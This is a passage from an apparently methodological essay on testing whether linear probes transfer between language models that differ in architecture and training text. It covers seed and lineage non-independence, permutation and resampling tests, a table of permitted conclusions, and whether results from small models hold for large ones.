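The interaction is harder to interpret than the two main effects because retained signal rarely goes far above 1. When one shared factor already brings it to 0.90, a second can add little. This ceiling alone could produce an interaction of −0.05, but not one of −0.60.

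### Why many models may provide little evidence

The 24 models in the example form 552 ordered pairs, but the results are not independent. Each model appears in 46 pairs, 23 as the source and 23 as the target, so one badly trained model can affect 46 scores.

To estimate the uncertainty, the experimenter should resample models instead of pairs. In each round, they draw six models with replacement from each of the four combinations, then recalculate the effects from all the pairs among the drawn models, excluding any pair made up of a model and its own copy. A few thousand rounds give a range for each effect.

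A permutation test can check whether architecture matters. The experimenter keeps the pair scores fixed, shuffles the labels "transformer" and "Mamba" among the models trained on the same corpus, and recalculates the architecture effect for each arrangement. The p-value is the share of arrangements with an effect at least as large as the one found with the true labels.

This test needs at least three seeds per combination. With two seeds, each corpus has four models and six ways to label them, which makes 36 arrangements in all. Swapping the two labels everywhere leaves the effect unchanged, so at least two arrangements always tie, and the p-value cannot go below 2/36, or 0.056. With three seeds, there are 400 arrangements and the minimum p-value is 0.005.

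More seeds give a better estimate for the architectures and corpora in the experiment, but they do not show what would happen with a third architecture. Bakker and Louizos calculated their standard errors from three repetitions with different seeds for the source data and probe. For their selected mathematics probes, the standard error was only 0.005 on the original group of models, yet the score fell almost to chance on GPT-OSS-20B.

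Finished models raise the same problem because many of them are relatives. Suppose a study tests a probe on 20 models, five from each of four lineages. If L is the variance between lineages and M is the variance between models within a lineage, the variance of the average score is

L/4 + M/20.

If lineage accounts for 90 percent of the variation, then L = 0.9 and M = 0.1 in units of the total variance, and the average has a variance of 0.23. The 20 models then give the same precision as about 1/0.23, or 4.3, independent models. If lineage accounts for half of the variation, they give the same precision as 6.7 independent models.

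Treating the 20 models as independent when they come from only four lineages can make the evidence look much stronger than it is. If two of the lineages are transformers and two are state-space models, there are only six ways to assign the architectures to the lineages, and a permutation test comparing same-architecture and different-architecture pairs cannot give a p-value below 2/6, or 0.33. Shuffling the 20 models as if they were unrelated could give a p-value of about 0.00001 from the same data.

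Biologists and linguists have long faced this difficulty, because related species and languages inherit features from common ancestors. *Challenges of sampling and how phylogenetic comparative methods help* (2022) explains that choosing a balanced sample of languages discards most of the data and still does not ensure independence. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing differences between relatives instead, since two sister species developed their differences after they separated. Another approach gives each family its own average in the statistical model, but *Computational Typology* (2025) notes that this ignores that some members of a family are more closely related than others.

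Felsenstein's method requires a family tree, which is hard to draw when language models take weights from one model and training text from several others. Resampling whole lineages is cruder, but it only requires deciding which models belong to the same lineage. With only four lineages, resampling gives an unreliable uncertainty range, so a study should also report the result for each lineage separately.

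### What each outcome permits

The experimenter should write down the permitted conclusions before scoring the probes.

| Outcome | Permitted conclusion |
|---|---|
| The source's native probe fails | None about transfer |
| The target's native probe fails | A linear probe cannot read the property in the target at the chosen layer |
| Native probes work, but transfer fails even between seeds of one architecture | This method cannot carry the probe, so the test is uninformative about architecture |
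| Native probes work, and transfer succeeds between seeds but fails between architectures trained on the same text | Both architectures contain the information, but arrange it in ways that this type of map cannot match |
| Transfer succeeds only with shared text | The shared geometry depends on the corpus |
| Transfer succeeds with shared text or shared architecture, but not with neither | Either link is enough, and substrate independence has no support |
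| Transfer succeeds with neither | The tested architectures share a geometry for this property without sharing documents |
| Transfer succeeds with neither, and the intervention works | The target also uses the carried direction |
| Transfer succeeds with neither, but the intervention has no effect | The geometry is shared, with no evidence of shared function |

When a probe fails to transfer but a native probe performs well, how to interpret the failure depends on the seed baseline. The mathematics probes that failed on GPT-OSS-20B could usefully be tested on an ordinary transformer trained on the same text as that model. If they also failed there, the mixture of experts would be an unlikely cause.

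### Can small models speak for large ones?

A small crossed experiment can show that an explanation is possible. If probes transfer between 160-million-parameter models that share neither text nor architecture, shared documents are not necessary for transfer in general. But the experiment cannot measure how much shared documents contribute to transfer between models hundreds of times larger.

Small models may also resemble each other because they learn the same simple word statistics, which any large English corpus would teach, and a probe might transfer between them for that reason. Michaelov and colleagues tried to predict the probabilities that models assign to words from three things: how common the word is, how often it follows the preceding four words, and how similar its meaning is to the context. After the earliest training steps, these explained at least half of the variation in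 every model, and up to 98 percent at their peak. The explained share fell furthest in the largest Pythia models. From step 80 onwards, the predictions of any two Parc models correlated at 0.93 or higher, even across architectures.

Increasing model size could make transfer easier or harder. If larger models converge, as Huh and colleagues propose, a probe that fails to transfer between small models might transfer between large ones. But transfer between the smallest and largest Llama models worked in only one direction, so a result at one size doesn't reliably predict the result at another.

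Repeating the crossed experiment at three or more model sizes would show how the results change with size. If the "neither" cell rose with size and the data effect shrank, shared text would become a less likely explanation for transfer between large models. If the data effect stayed the same or grew, shared text would remain a serious explanation. The computation required limits the size of such an experiment, since it grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. Models ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, would need about 4,200 hours each, or about 100,000 hours for all 24.

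The experimenter could also use the trend to predict the retained signal between existing larger models, such as Pythia-1.4B and Mamba-1.4B, and then move probes between them to check the prediction. An accurate prediction would be some reason to trust the small models as a guide to larger ones, but only for the "same text" column of the design, because these two models share a corpus.
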